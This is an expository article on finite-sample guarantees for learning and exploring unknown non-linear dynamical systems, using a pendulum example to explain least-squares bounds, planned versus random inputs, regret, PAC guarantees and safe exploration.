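# Finite-sample bounds for exploring unknown non-linear dynamical systems: what they guarantee and what they assume

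## What does a finite-sample bound on exploration say?

A finite-sample bound, or sample complexity bound, is a theorem that a stated number of measurements is enough to bring an error below a stated level with at least a stated probability. Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning prove such bounds for machines that must learn by trial how a physical system responds to them, for example a drone in gusty air or a racing car near the limit of its grip. Exploration is the part of this process in which the machine acts to gather data. Because its actions determine which data it gets, a bound on exploration has to account for the choice of actions as well as the statistics of estimation.

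The older literature on estimating dynamics from data mostly proved asymptotic convergence, which describes the limit of infinitely many samples and gives no error bound at any finite time. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, date early finite-sample work to the 1990s and describe a recent revival, which has produced a fairly complete theory for linear systems whose state the learner can observe. Non-linear systems are harder. Mania, Jordan and Recht (2020), in *Active Learning for Nonlinear System Identification with Guarantees*, wrote that researchers then understood sample complexity only for systems with discrete states and actions, or for systems that random inputs are enough to identify. Wang and Tyagi (2026), in *Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory*, claim the first finite-sample guarantees for non-linear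 systems that switch randomly between modes of behaviour during a single run.

### The system and its vocabulary

The theory divides time into steps. At step $t$ the system is in a state $x(t)$, the learner applies an input $u(t)$, and the next state is

$$x(t+1) = f(x(t),u(t)) + w(t).$$

The function $f$, called the dynamics, is unknown, and $w(t)$ is random noise.

Take a pendulum with a motor at its hinge. Its state consists of an angular velocity $v$ and an angle $q$, and the input is the torque of the motor. Mania and colleagues turn the textbook equation of motion into steps of length $\Delta$:

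$$v(t+1) = v(t) + a_1 v(t) + a_2 \sin q(t) + a_3 u(t) + w_1(t)$$
$$q(t+1) = q(t) + \Delta\, v(t) + w_2(t)$$

The three unknown numbers stand for friction ($a_1$), gravity ($a_2$) and the effect of the motor ($a_3$). For a rod one metre long and steps of 0.05 seconds, $a_2$ is about −0.49.

The state contains everything about the past that matters for the next step, so the pendulum's state must include its velocity as well as its angle. State and input together have dimension $D = 3$ here, and $f$ is a function of these three variables. A policy is a rule that picks the input from the state, such as "push in the direction of the swing". Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and inputs. A single step, from $x(t)$ and $u(t)$ to $x(t+1)$, is a transition. In an episodic setting, somebody resets the pendulum after every $H$ steps, say by stopping it and letting it hang,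 and the learner tries again with its current model. In a non-episodic setting there are no resets, so the learner has a single unbroken trajectory and must continue from whatever state it reaches.

The sine makes this system non-linear and makes exploration matter. Data from small swings of the pendulum fit $a_2 q$ about as well as $a_2 \sin q$, although the two differ greatly near the top. If a learner starts with the right feature map, it has only three numbers to estimate and can extrapolate from small swings. A feature map is a function $\phi$ of state and input, and the right one makes the dynamics linear in its features (here $v$, $\sin q$ and $u$). Without that map, the learner needs data from the upper half of the circle and a more flexible model, such as a Gaussian process, which attaches an uncertainty to every point.

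Theorems also need assumptions about the noise and about $f$. Noise $w$ is bounded if its size never exceeds a fixed number. It is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$ if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$; formally, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda w}] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every real $\lambda$. Bounded noise with mean zero is always sub-Gaussian, but sub-Gaussian noise can be unbounded, as normal noise is. In a dynamical system, the sub-Gaussian condition usually has to hold given everything that has happened so far, and authors then call the noise conditionally sub-Gaussian.

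The usual condition on $f$ is Lipschitz continuity, which means that moving the argument by a distance $r$ changes the value by at most $Lr$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. The sine has $L = 1$, so an error of 0.1 radians in the pendulum's angle changes gravity's contribution to the next velocity by at most 0.049 radians per second. The condition rules out jumps, so a measurement at one point gives some information about nearby points.

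### The parts of a bound

Tsiamis and colleagues define sample complexity as the smallest number $N_c$ such that, for every system in a chosen class,

$$P(\text{error} \ge \varepsilon) \le \delta \quad \text{whenever } N \ge N_c.$$

Here $N$ is the number of transitions, $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy the user asks for, and $\delta$ is the failure probability. With $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem can still hold if one learning run in twenty ends with a larger error. The number $N_c$ depends on the class of systems, the estimation algorithm and the exploration policy. The inequality must hold for every system in the class. Otherwise, an algorithm could ignore its data, always return the same three numbers for the pendulum, and satisfy the inequality for the one pendulum those numbers describe.

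Their simplest example is a system without inputs, $x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + w(t)$, with normal noise of variance 1 and $|a| < 1$. Least squares, which picks the value of $a$ with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors, reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

$$N \ge \max\left\{ c' \ln\frac{1}{\delta},\;\; c\,\frac{1-a^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta} \right\}.$$

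Most finite-sample bounds have the same ingredients. Halving the error $\varepsilon$ quadruples the term that contains it. Lowering the failure probability $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies the amount of data required by only 2.3, because $\delta$ sits inside a logarithm. The term with $c'$ is the burn-in time, the least amount of data needed for the estimate to be meaningful, however large an error the user would accept. The constants $c$ and $c'$ are universal, meaning they are the same for every system. Tsiamis and colleagues warn that they are typically large.

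The factor $1-a^2$ depends on the system. It is 0.75 for $a = 0.5$ and about 0.02 for $a = 0.99$, so, ignoring burn-in, the system closer to instability needs nearly 38 times fewer samples. Its state moves further from zero, which gives a stronger signal against the same noise.

The bound depends on $a$, the number the learner is trying to estimate. Tsiamis and colleagues accept that this limits the practical use of such formulas, and value them mainly for explaining what makes a system hard to learn. A learner can also compute a confidence region from its data, knowing little beyond the size of the noise. But it can do this only after collecting the data, so the region can't be used to work out in advance how many samples are needed.

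### A regression with one unknown number

An even simpler problem brings out the role of exploration. Suppose that

$$x(t+1) = \theta\,\phi(t) + w(t),$$

where $\theta$ is a single unknown number, somebody has fixed the values $\phi(t)$ in advance, and the noise terms are independent and sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma = 0.1$. One might think of $\phi(t)$ as 1 when the pendulum is in the upper half of its circle and 0 otherwise, with $\theta$ an effect that operates only up there.

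The least-squares estimate is $\hat\theta = \sum \phi(t)x(t+1) / \sum \phi(t)^2$. Substituting the equation for $x(t+1)$ gives its error:

$$\hat\theta - \theta = \frac{\sum \phi(t) w(t)}{\sum \phi(t)^2}.$$

The numerator is a weighted sum of independent noise terms with fixed weights, so it is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma\sqrt{\sum\phi(t)^2}$. Dividing by the denominator leaves an error with scale $\sigma/\sqrt{\sum\phi(t)^2}$, and the standard tail inequality for sub-Gaussian variables then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

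$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\sum \phi(t)^2}}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ the factor $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 40}$ is about 0.27. Suppose the learner has $N = 100$ transitions. If $\phi(t) = 1$ at every step, the sum is 100 and the error bound is about 0.027. If $\phi(t) = 1$ at only one step and 0 at the rest, the sum is 1 and the bound is about 0.27, because $\theta$ has no influence on the other 99 transitions and they contain only noise. At that rate of one useful step in a hundred, the learner would need 10,000 transitions to reach 0.027. Where the samples lie therefore matters as much as how many there are, and a bound stated only in terms of $N$ must rely on assumptions that ensure the samples fall in useful places.

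The same structure appears in larger problems. Tsiamis and colleagues split the least-squares error into a noise factor and a factor for the richness of the data. In the scalar example, the richness factor is $1/\sqrt{\sum\phi(t)^2}$, which is 0.1 in the good case and 1 in the bad one, while the noise factor has the same bound in both. With several unknown parameters, the matrix $\sum \phi(t)\phi(t)^\top$ replaces the sum of squares, and the richness factor depends on its smallest eigenvalue, which corresponds to the direction the data cover worst. A learner can have plenty of data in every other direction and still have a large error. For switching systems, Wang and Tyagi find convergence rates that depend on $N p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of mode $i$. For a mode with probability 0.01, a run of 100 transitions has an effective sample size of 1, much like the single useful step above.

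### Data that the learner chooses

The derivation assumed that $\phi(t)$ was fixed beforehand. In active exploration, the learner chooses inputs to reach states where its model is uncertain. These choices depend on earlier measurements, so later features depend on earlier noise, and the numerator is no longer a sum with fixed weights.

This can make the formula above fail. Suppose that $\theta$ is 0, and that the learner keeps $\phi(t) = 1$ until its estimate after $m$ measurements lies further than $0.27/\sqrt{m}$ from zero, and then stops measuring. This amounts to collecting data until the result looks significant. If the noise is normal, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the learner eventually stops with probability one, though it may take very long, and the formula then excludes the true value. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Normalized Martingales and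 Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* that, in general, the tail inequality holds for features of any size if they are fixed in advance. It fails for features that depend on past noise, and with more than one unknown parameter no non-trivial inequality can hold for all such features regardless of their scale.

What adaptively chosen data need is a martingale version of the inequality. A martingale is a running sum whose next increment has mean zero given the past, whatever that past was. The sum of $\phi(t)w(t)$ keeps this property as long as the learner picks $\phi(t)$ before the noise $w(t)$ occurs. From this property and conditionally sub-Gaussian noise, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, derive a bound that holds at all times simultaneously, so that the learner may also stop whenever it likes. Their proof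 adds a fixed positive term to the sum of squares. When $\phi(t)$ is always 0 or 1 and the learner has had $m$ useful steps, the result is

$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+m}{m^2}\left(1 + 2\ln\frac{\sqrt{1+m}}{\delta}\right)}.$$

With the same noise and the same $\delta$, this comes to about 0.034 for 100 useful steps and 0.39 for one, against 0.027 and 0.27 for fixed features. Allowing the data to be chosen adaptively therefore raises the error bound by about a quarter with 100 useful steps and by somewhat under a half with one, which seems a modest increase.

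### What a bound limits, and what it counts

Two theorems that both use the symbols $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can bound different errors. For the pendulum, Mania and colleagues bound the parameter error, which is how far the estimates of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are from their true values. This error makes sense only if the dynamics have known features. Without them, one can bound the largest gap between the learned and the true $f$ over some region of states and inputs. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) do this in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* for the region that the system can reach under safe policies.

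A user who only wants the pendulum to stand upright may not care about the model at all. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) therefore bounds how much less reward the final policy earns than the best policy available. If the rewards during learning also matter, the natural quantity to bound is regret, the total reward lost while learning compared with a policy chosen with knowledge of the dynamics. *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Muehlebach, He and Jordan, 2025) proves bounds of this type.

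The four works also count different things and make different assumptions about noise and resets:

| Work | What it bounds | What it counts | Resets | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania and colleagues | Parameter error | Transitions, $N$ | No | Bounded |
| Prajapat and colleagues | Model error over a region | Model updates, $n$ | No | Bounded and conditionally sub-Gaussian |
| As and colleagues | Shortfall of the final policy | Episodes, $n$ | Yes | Gaussian |
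| Muehlebach and colleagues | Regret | Transitions, $N$ | No | Gaussian or sub-Gaussian |

An episode of $H$ steps contains $H$ transitions, so with $H = 1{,}000$, a bound of 100 episodes allows 100,000 transitions and is weaker than a bound of 50,000 transitions for the same target. The learner of Prajapat and colleagues updates its model after a planned trajectory of at most $H$ steps, so $n$ updates take up to $nH$ steps of real time. Transitions may also not all be equally informative. Mania and colleagues can guarantee only one informative measurement per planned trajectory, so $N$ transitions count as roughly $N/H$ in their bound.

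Even when the bounds are all counted in transitions, their targets differ. Relating model error to a policy's shortfall requires knowing how errors build up over a trajectory. If the model is wrong by at most $e$ at each step and the dynamics under the policy have Lipschitz constant $L$, a noise-free prediction $h$ steps ahead can be off by $e(1 + L + \dots + L^{h-1})$. Prajapat and colleagues use a sum of this form, with the noise bound added to $e$. A model error that is negligible for one system may therefore make the model useless for another. For $e = 0.001$ and $h = 20$, the formula gives 0.057 when $L = 1.1$ and 6.6 when $L = 1.5$.

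Regret bounds are even harder to convert into other guarantees. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) compares regret with PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees for episodic problems with finitely many states. A PAC guarantee limits the number of episodes in which the policy falls short of optimal by more than $\varepsilon$. A total regret of 100 over 10,000 episodes could come from 100 episodes that each lose 1 or from 10,000 episodes that each lose 0.01. In the paper's example of medical treatment, this is the difference between a few severe complications and many minor side effects. Low regret does not imply any finite PAC guarantee, because an algorithm whose expected regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes on every problem has to keep trying apparently inferior actions forever.

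A PAC guarantee can also be converted into a regret bound, but the resulting bound is loose. Suppose that at most $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes lose more than $\varepsilon$, and that no episode loses more than 1. Then the total loss over $n$ episodes is at most $C/\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon n$, which grows like $n^{2/3}$ for the best choice of $\varepsilon$. A direct analysis of regret typically gives $\sqrt{n}$. For a million episodes, ignoring constants, the converted bound is 10,000 and the direct bound is 1,000. Dann and colleagues prove that a PAC guarantee of this order cannot in general yield a regret bound better than $n^{2/3}$.

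### Safe reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning an agent learns a policy from the rewards its actions bring, and safe reinforcement learning adds requirements about harm. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adopts a definition by Javier García and a co-author, which covers problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" allows two different requirements. If only the final policy has to be safe, the pendulum may hit an end stop a thousand times in a simulator, provided that the policy installed on the real machine never does so. If the agent learns on the real machine, every intermediate policy has to be safe too. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) notes that the performance of most algorithms oscillates during learning, so a safe final policy is no evidence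 that the earlier ones were safe. As and colleagues use the term safe exploration for the stricter case, and note that many well-known methods for learning under constraints do not achieve it. The constraint also varies between papers. As and colleagues require the expected total cost of an episode to stay below a limit in every episode, whereas Prajapat and colleagues require the state to stay inside a permitted region at every time step, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for the whole run. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "safety complexity" for the question of how much data an agent needs to find a safe policy. An agent that must be safe from its first step also needs a safe seed, a set of states or policies known to be safe before it collects any data, because without one it has no permissible first move.

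## When must inputs be planned, and how many samples does that take?

Suppose that a learner knows the features of a system but not how they combine. The dynamics are then

$$x(t+1) = A\,\phi(x(t),u(t)) + w(t),$$

where the known map $\phi$ returns $k$ features, and $A$ is an unknown matrix with one row for each of the $d$ dimensions of the state. For the pendulum, $d = 2$, $k = 3$, and the features are $v$, $\sin q$ and $u$. Engineers have fitted models of this kind to a helicopter and to the flow of a fluid behind an obstacle. Every linear system with an observable state is a special case, and for linear systems random inputs are enough to estimate $A$ from one trajectory. One might hope for the same with non-linear features, since the unknown part of the model is still linear.

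### A region that random inputs miss

This hope fails in general. Mania and colleagues give a counterexample in which state and input both have $d$ dimensions, and the behaviour changes when the norm of the state (its distance from zero) passes 3/2:

$$x(t+1) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 x(t) + u(t) & \text{if } \lVert x(t)\rVert \le 3/2,\\ A_2\,x(t) + u(t) & \text{if } \lVert x(t)\rVert > 3/2.\end{cases}$$

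The system starts at zero and has no noise. Inputs with norm above 1 have no effect, so the learner can't simply use larger inputs. The matrix $A_2$ only matters when the state's norm exceeds 3/2, so a learner that never reaches such a state learns nothing about it.

Holding the input at one fixed unit vector solves the problem quickly. The norm of the state is 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three. Suppose instead that each input is drawn at random from the unit sphere. In high dimensions two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so lengths add by Pythagoras' theorem, and the norm stays near $\sqrt{1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + \dots} \approx 1.15$. To cross the boundary in one step, the new input has to point roughly the same way as the current state. Even in the most favourable case, with the state already at norm 3/2, the cosine of the angle between them must exceed 0.458, which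 has probability at most $e^{-0.105d}$. For $d = 100$ that is about 3 in 100,000 per step, and for $d = 200$ it is less than one in a billion. The example is much less persuasive in two dimensions, because about a fifth of random inputs cross the boundary in one step from a state of norm 1.15.

### When random inputs are enough

The counterexample relies on a feature that is exactly zero wherever random inputs take the state. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Non-asymptotic Guarantees* that many physical systems have no such feature, because their features are real-analytic. A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals its Taylor series at that point. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are the features of the pendulum and a standard quadrotor model. An analytic function that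 is zero throughout some region, however small, is zero everywhere, so every region the state visits contains some information about every parameter.

A longer version of this work, Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, has a new proof and several further counterexamples. It makes these assumptions:

- The features are real-analytic and linearly independent, so that no feature is a combination of the others.
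- Noise and inputs are independent random draws with mean zero. They are bounded, vary in every direction, and have distributions with at least some continuous part.
- The system is locally input-to-state stable, which here means that bounded noise and bounded inputs keep the state bounded.

Under these conditions there are numbers $s > 0$ and $p > 0$ with the following property. Whatever has happened so far, and for every unit vector $v$, the next feature vector satisfies $|v^\top\phi| \ge s$ with probability at least $p$. No direction in feature space can then go unexplored for long. With probability at least $1 - 3\delta$, least squares satisfies

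$$\lVert \hat A - A\rVert \le \frac{90\,\sigma}{p}\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta) + k\ln\big(10\,b_\phi^2/(p s^2)\big)}{s^2 N}}$$

once $N \ge \frac{10}{p^2}\big(\ln(1/\delta) + 2k\ln(10\,b_\phi/(ps))\big)$. Here $\sigma$ is the sub-Gaussian scale of the noise and $b_\phi$ is the largest norm that the feature vector can have. The error falls as $1/\sqrt N$, as it does for linear systems.

The burn-in is about 1,600 transitions for a system of the pendulum's size with $\sigma = 0.1$, $b_\phi = 2$, $s = 0.1$, $p = 0.5$ and a total failure probability of 0.05. With the same values, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes about 110 million transitions.

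The proof fixes the current state and input and a unit vector $v$. The next value of $v^\top\phi$ is then an analytic function of the coming noise and input. This function isn't zero everywhere, because the features are linearly independent, so its zeros have zero volume. Noise with a continuous part misses them with positive probability, so the mean square of $v^\top\phi$ is positive. The mean square varies continuously with $v$ and the current state and input, which all range over closed and bounded sets, so it has a positive minimum. The Paley–Zygmund inequality, which limits how often a variable with a bounded fourth moment can fall far below its root mean square, then gives $s$ and $p$.

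This argument proves that $s$ and $p$ exist but gives no formula for them, and they can be very small. Suppose an engineer is unsure about the force gravity exerts on the pendulum and includes both $q$ and $\sin q$ as features. The two differ by at most 0.00017 for swings of up to 0.1 radians, and by as much as 0.16 for swings of up to one radian, which is about 950 times more. The required $N$ grows as $1/s^2$, so if $s$ scales with this difference, the wider swings reduce $N$ by a factor of roughly 900,000. Analyticity ensures that small swings are eventually enough, but a learner that can plan wide swings should do so.

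The dependence on dimension is open for the same reason. The bound's explicit dimension factor grows like $\sqrt{d + k}$, up to logarithms, but $s$ and $p$ may also depend on the dimensions, and Musavi and colleagues leave this dependence to future work. Earlier work found dimension-free constants for bilinear systems, which contain products of state and input, but analytic systems in general can't be expected to have them. For example, the jump at norm 3/2 in the counterexample above can be replaced with the steep S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-20(\lVert x\rVert^2 - 9/4)})$, which is analytic. At norm 1.15, where random inputs typically keep the state, this curve is about $10^{-8}$, so a sample taken there gives about $10^{16}$ times less information about $A_2$ than one taken well beyond the boundary. If the steepness grows with $d$, this loss is exponential in $d$.

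### Smooth features and discrete noise

Having derivatives of every order is not enough to rescue random inputs. The function $f(z)$ that equals $e^{-1/z^2}$ for $z > 0$ and 0 otherwise has all its derivatives, yet it is exactly zero on half the line. Musavi and colleagues use it in the system

$$x(t+1) = a\,f(x(t)-4) + b\,u(t) + w(t),$$

with $a = b = 1$, inputs uniform on $[-2,2]$ and noise uniform on $[-1,1]$. Starting from zero, the state never exceeds 3. The term with $a$ is always zero, and no amount of data reveals $a$.

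Planning would not help here either, as long as the inputs stay within $[-2,2]$. While the state is below 4, the next state depends only on the current input and noise, whose sum is at most 3, so the state cannot reach 4. Random inputs from the wider range $[-4,4]$ would take the state past 4 in at least 3% of steps, so the learner needs larger inputs rather than planned ones. The example with the constant input makes a better case for planning, because planned inputs succeed in that system while random inputs of the same length fail.

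Gaussian inputs and noise occasionally take large values, so for this case Musavi and colleagues build a $d$-dimensional version in which only states with norm above $d$ are informative. A random input plus the noise typically has norm about $\sqrt{2d}$, which is about 14 for $d = 100$, and the probability of an informative state falls exponentially with $d$.

The condition on the noise also matters. If one coordinate of the state is pure noise that takes only the values $\pi$ and $-\pi$, and the feature is the sine of that coordinate, then the feature is zero at every step even though it is analytic.

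### A faster rate from bounded noise

Set-membership estimation, an alternative to least squares, keeps every matrix that is consistent with the data and a known bound on the noise at every step. For example, if the regression has one unknown number $\theta$, with $\phi(t) = 1$ and noise uniform on $[-0.1, 0.1]$, each measurement confines $\theta$ to an interval of width 0.2. After $N$ measurements, the intersection of these intervals has an average width of $0.4/(N+1)$. For $N = 10{,}000$ this is 0.00004, while the standard error of least squares is about 0.0006.

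Musavi and colleagues prove a rate of order $1/N$, up to logarithms, for analytic systems under random inputs. The proof also assumes that the noise comes close to its bounds often enough, as uniform noise does, and that the learner knows the true bound. If the learner in the example uses a bound of 0.11 instead, the interval never gets narrower than 0.02.

This rate and the least-squares rate both still hold when the learner adds random perturbations to an analytic policy that keeps the system stable. The learner can then pursue a control objective while gathering data, without a separate exploration phase.

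### Planning towards the least explored direction

For systems that random inputs can't identify, Mania and colleagues propose a method for choosing which data to collect. It uses the matrix $G = \sum\phi(t)\phi(t)^\top$, where the sum runs over the feature vectors $\phi(t)$ of all transitions so far. It also uses $v$, the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of $G$, which is the least explored direction. The score $\phi^\top G^{-1}\phi$ measures the model's uncertainty at any possible feature vector $\phi$. If $G$ is diagonal with entries 100, 100 and 1, the feature vector $(1,0,0)$ scores 0.01 and $(0,0,1)$ scores 1.

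The learner first computes a least-squares estimate $\hat A$ from some initial data. It then repeats three steps.

1. Plan. Treating $\hat A$ as correct and ignoring noise, the learner looks for at most $H$ steps of inputs that lead from the current state to a feature vector with $|v^\top\phi| \ge \alpha/2$, or to one whose score is at least a threshold $\tau$.
2. Track. After each real step the learner observes the state and picks the input that brings the predicted next state closest to the plan. If an input with a score of at least $\tau$ is available on the way, it uses that input instead and abandons the plan.
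3. Re-estimate. The learner recomputes $\hat A$ from all the data so far.

For a pendulum that has only made small swings, the least explored direction is probably close to $\sin q$. The learner then plans to bring the rod near the horizontal, where $\sin q$ is 1 or −1. The upright position would be a poor target because $\sin q$ is zero there and gravity does not change the velocity.

Planning of this kind is computationally intractable in general. Mania and colleagues assume an oracle that solves it, and count only the data.

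### The six assumptions and the theorem

| Assumption | Requirement | For the pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Smooth features | $\phi$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ | $L = 1$ |
| 2. Bounded features | $\lVert\phi\rVert \le b_\phi$ everywhere | Holds with friction and a limit on the torque |
| 3. Tracking | From any state, some input follows a reference trajectory so well that, without noise, one step multiplies the distance to it by at most $\rho$ | $\rho = 1 + \Delta$ |
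| 4. Controllability | From any state and for any unit vector $v$, noise-free inputs reach $\lvert v^\top\phi\rvert \ge \alpha$ within $H$ steps | Holds for some $\alpha$ and $H$ |
| 5. Small noise | Independent, mean zero, with norm at most $b_w \le \alpha/\big(c_1 L(1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{H-1})\big)$ | Strict, because $\rho > 1$ |
| 6. Initial data | The smallest eigenvalue of $G$ exceeds a threshold from the start | The learner needs a fairly accurate first model |

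The counterexample's jump at norm 3/2 violates the first assumption, so the theorem covers only a smoothed version of that system. If the jump is spread over a width of 0.1, $L$ is roughly 15, and the noise limit shrinks accordingly.

The fifth assumption is stricter than it looks because the noise it allows shrinks quickly as the plan gets longer. With $\Delta = 0.05$ the pendulum has $\rho = 1.05$, so the sum $1 + \rho + \dots + \rho^{H-1}$ is 33 for $H = 20$ and about 2,600 for $H = 100$. The constant $c_1$ must exceed 2 in the first version of the paper and 4 in the 2022 journal version. Under the journal version, the noise has to stay below about $\alpha/130$ for a one-second plan and $\alpha/10{,}000$ for a five-second plan. Mania and colleagues justify a limit of this kind by arguing that feedback can't cancel large noise, and that the state would never settle in the small regions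 where the learner wants data.

Given the six assumptions, the theorem guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

$$\lVert\hat A - A\rVert \le c_5\,\frac{b_w}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{d + k\ln(b_\phi^2 N) + \ln\frac{\pi^2 N}{6\delta}}{N/H - N_e}}$$

for every $N \ge 32\,k\,b_\phi^2H/\alpha^2 + H N_e$.

Unlike the error bound of an ordinary regression, this bound depends on the controllability $\alpha$ and the horizon $H$. The controllability is the signal that the learner can produce in the hardest direction, so doubling it halves the error bound. The horizon is the length of the longest plan the learner may need, and it divides $N$ because each plan guarantees only one informative sample. A longer horizon usually allows a larger $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ doubles when $H$ quadruples, $\sqrt H/\alpha$ stays the same, so the bound changes only through $N_e$, and the noise limit becomes stricter.

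The number $N_e$ is the most plans that can end at a feature vector with a high score instead of the least explored direction. It satisfies

$$N_e = \left\lceil\frac{2k}{\ln(1+\tau/2)}\,\ln\frac{2k b_\phi^2}{\ln(1+\tau/2)}\right\rceil, \qquad \tau = \frac{c_4}{d + k\ln(b_\phi^2N) + \ln\frac{\pi^2N^2}{6\delta}}.$$

Since $\tau$ is small, $N_e$ is of order $k(d + k\ln N)$, times another logarithm.

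Suppose that $d = 2$, $k = 3$, $b_\phi = 2$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $H = 20$, $b_w = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The paper doesn't fix the universal constants, but setting $c_1 = 8$ and $c_3 = 1$, where $c_3$ comes from the least-squares error bound, allows $c_4 = 1/9$ in the journal version. With these values the theorem gives no error bound for a million transitions, because $N_e$ is about 89,000 and the learner has made only 50,000 plans. It starts to apply at about 1.9 million transitions, or 26 hours of pendulum time. At 4 million transitions the error bound is about 0.00005 times the last constant, $c_5$. Nearly all the difficulty is in the burn-in. The error is tiny once the bound applies, mainly because the fifth assumption forces the noise to be tiny. The sixth assumption also removes part of the difficulty, since with these constants it requires the initial data to determine $A$ to within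 about 0.0015.

### Why a failed attempt still yields an informative sample

The learner plans with a model that may be wrong, so the real system may not end up where the plan leads. The proof's central idea is that the model can be badly wrong only where data are scarce, and a sample from such a place is valuable even if the system missed its target.

The proof uses a confidence bound for adaptively chosen data. At all times simultaneously, the model's prediction error at a feature vector $\phi$ is at most $\mu\sqrt{\phi^\top G^{-1}\phi}$, where $\mu$ is proportional to $b_w$ and grows slowly with $N$. The threshold $\tau$ is set so that $\mu\sqrt\tau$ is a constant multiple of the noise bound (one third with the example's constants). So wherever the score is below $\tau$, the model's prediction error is smaller than the noise bound.

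Suppose that every feature vector on the plan, and every one within reach along the real trajectory, scores below $\tau$. Then at each step the distance between the planned and real trajectories is at most $\rho$ times its previous value, plus the noise and three model errors, each small because the scores are below $\tau$. Because the noise is limited, the real feature vector differs from the planned one by at most $\alpha/4$ after at most $H$ steps. The plan ended with $|v^\top\phi| \ge \alpha/2$, so the real trajectory ends with at least $\alpha/4$, which gives the learner a useful measurement in its weakest direction.

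Otherwise some score reaches $\tau$. If this happens along the real trajectory, the learner takes the sample immediately. If it happens on the plan, tracking was accurate up to that point, so the real system passes close by and produces a sample that scores at least $\tau/2$. Either way, the sample multiplies the determinant of $G$ by at least $1 + \tau/2$. Because the features are bounded, this can happen at most $N_e$ times. The remaining plans, at least $N/H - N_e$, each provide a measurement in the direction that was weakest when the learner made the plan.

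It remains to show that such measurements raise the smallest eigenvalue of $G$. If $K$ plans succeed in this way, a proposition in the paper gives a lower bound on that eigenvalue of

$$\frac{\alpha^2K}{32\,k} - \frac{k-1}{2}\,b_\phi^2.$$

The factor $1/k$ appears because the $K$ measurements must cover $k$ directions. Mania and colleagues note that it can't be removed from the proposition, because a learner that cycles through $k$ perpendicular directions gives each only $K/k$ measurements. But the last step of their proof uses the bound without this factor, in both the first version and the journal version. Restoring it makes the error bound $\sqrt k$ times larger and the first burn-in term $k$ times larger. The rate in $N$ doesn't change. The difference is small for three features, but for a hundred the error bound is ten times larger, so the dimension dependence in the printed theorem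 looks too optimistic.

The noise bound $b_w$ can contain a further dimension factor because it limits the norm of the whole noise vector. Mania and colleagues point out that this norm can be much larger than the sub-Gaussian scale used in ordinary regression bounds. If each of 100 coordinates has independent noise of scale 0.01, the norm is about 0.1.

### How much planning saves on a pendulum

The pendulum has analytic features, so random inputs are enough to identify it, and planning can only make identification faster. Musavi and colleagues compared the two in simulation, with two unknown parameters and a target precision of 0.0001. Averages over five runs were:

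| Inputs and estimator | Samples | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Random, least squares | 160,000 | 12 seconds |
| Planned, least squares | 41,000 | 20 seconds |
| Random, set-membership | 3,500 | 187 seconds |

Planning the inputs reduced the number of samples by a factor of about four, while keeping random inputs and changing the estimator reduced it by a factor of more than forty. The comparison isn't entirely even, because least squares had to bring its actual error below the target and keep it there, whereas set-membership estimation had to shrink its whole uncertainty interval below the target. There were also only five runs, and the standard deviation for planned inputs was 28,000 samples. Still, on a system this small and with noise that reaches its bounds, it seems that a learner short of data should consider its estimator before planning its inputs.

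### Exploring for a particular task

The theorem of Mania and colleagues treats all directions in feature space alike, and its controllability assumption is that the learner can reach every one of them. They suggest that this may be unnecessary, because if the features can never point in some direction, the learner can't estimate that part of $A$ but doesn't need it for prediction or control either. Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson go further in *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (2023), arguing that a learner who wants a good controller should concentrate on the parameters that most affect its cost, since some may matter far more than others. When the task is to hold a pendulum upright, for example, the velocity stays small, so an error in the friction coefficient probably does little harm.

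A standard expansion shows how parameters get their weights. Let $\theta$ stand for the true parameters, and let $J(\hat\theta)$ be the cost, on the true system, of the controller that would be optimal if the estimate $\hat\theta$ were correct. This cost is lowest at $\hat\theta = \theta$, so its first derivative is zero there. For small errors,

$$J(\hat\theta) - J(\theta) \approx \tfrac12(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top M\,(\hat\theta-\theta),$$

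where $M$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The covariance of the least-squares error is about $\sigma^2G^{-1}$ in large samples, which makes the expected excess cost about $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(MG^{-1})$. It falls as $1/N$, although the parameter error falls only as $1/\sqrt N$. A task-directed learner chooses its inputs to make this trace small, whereas the method of Mania and colleagues tries to raise the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ whatever $M$ is.

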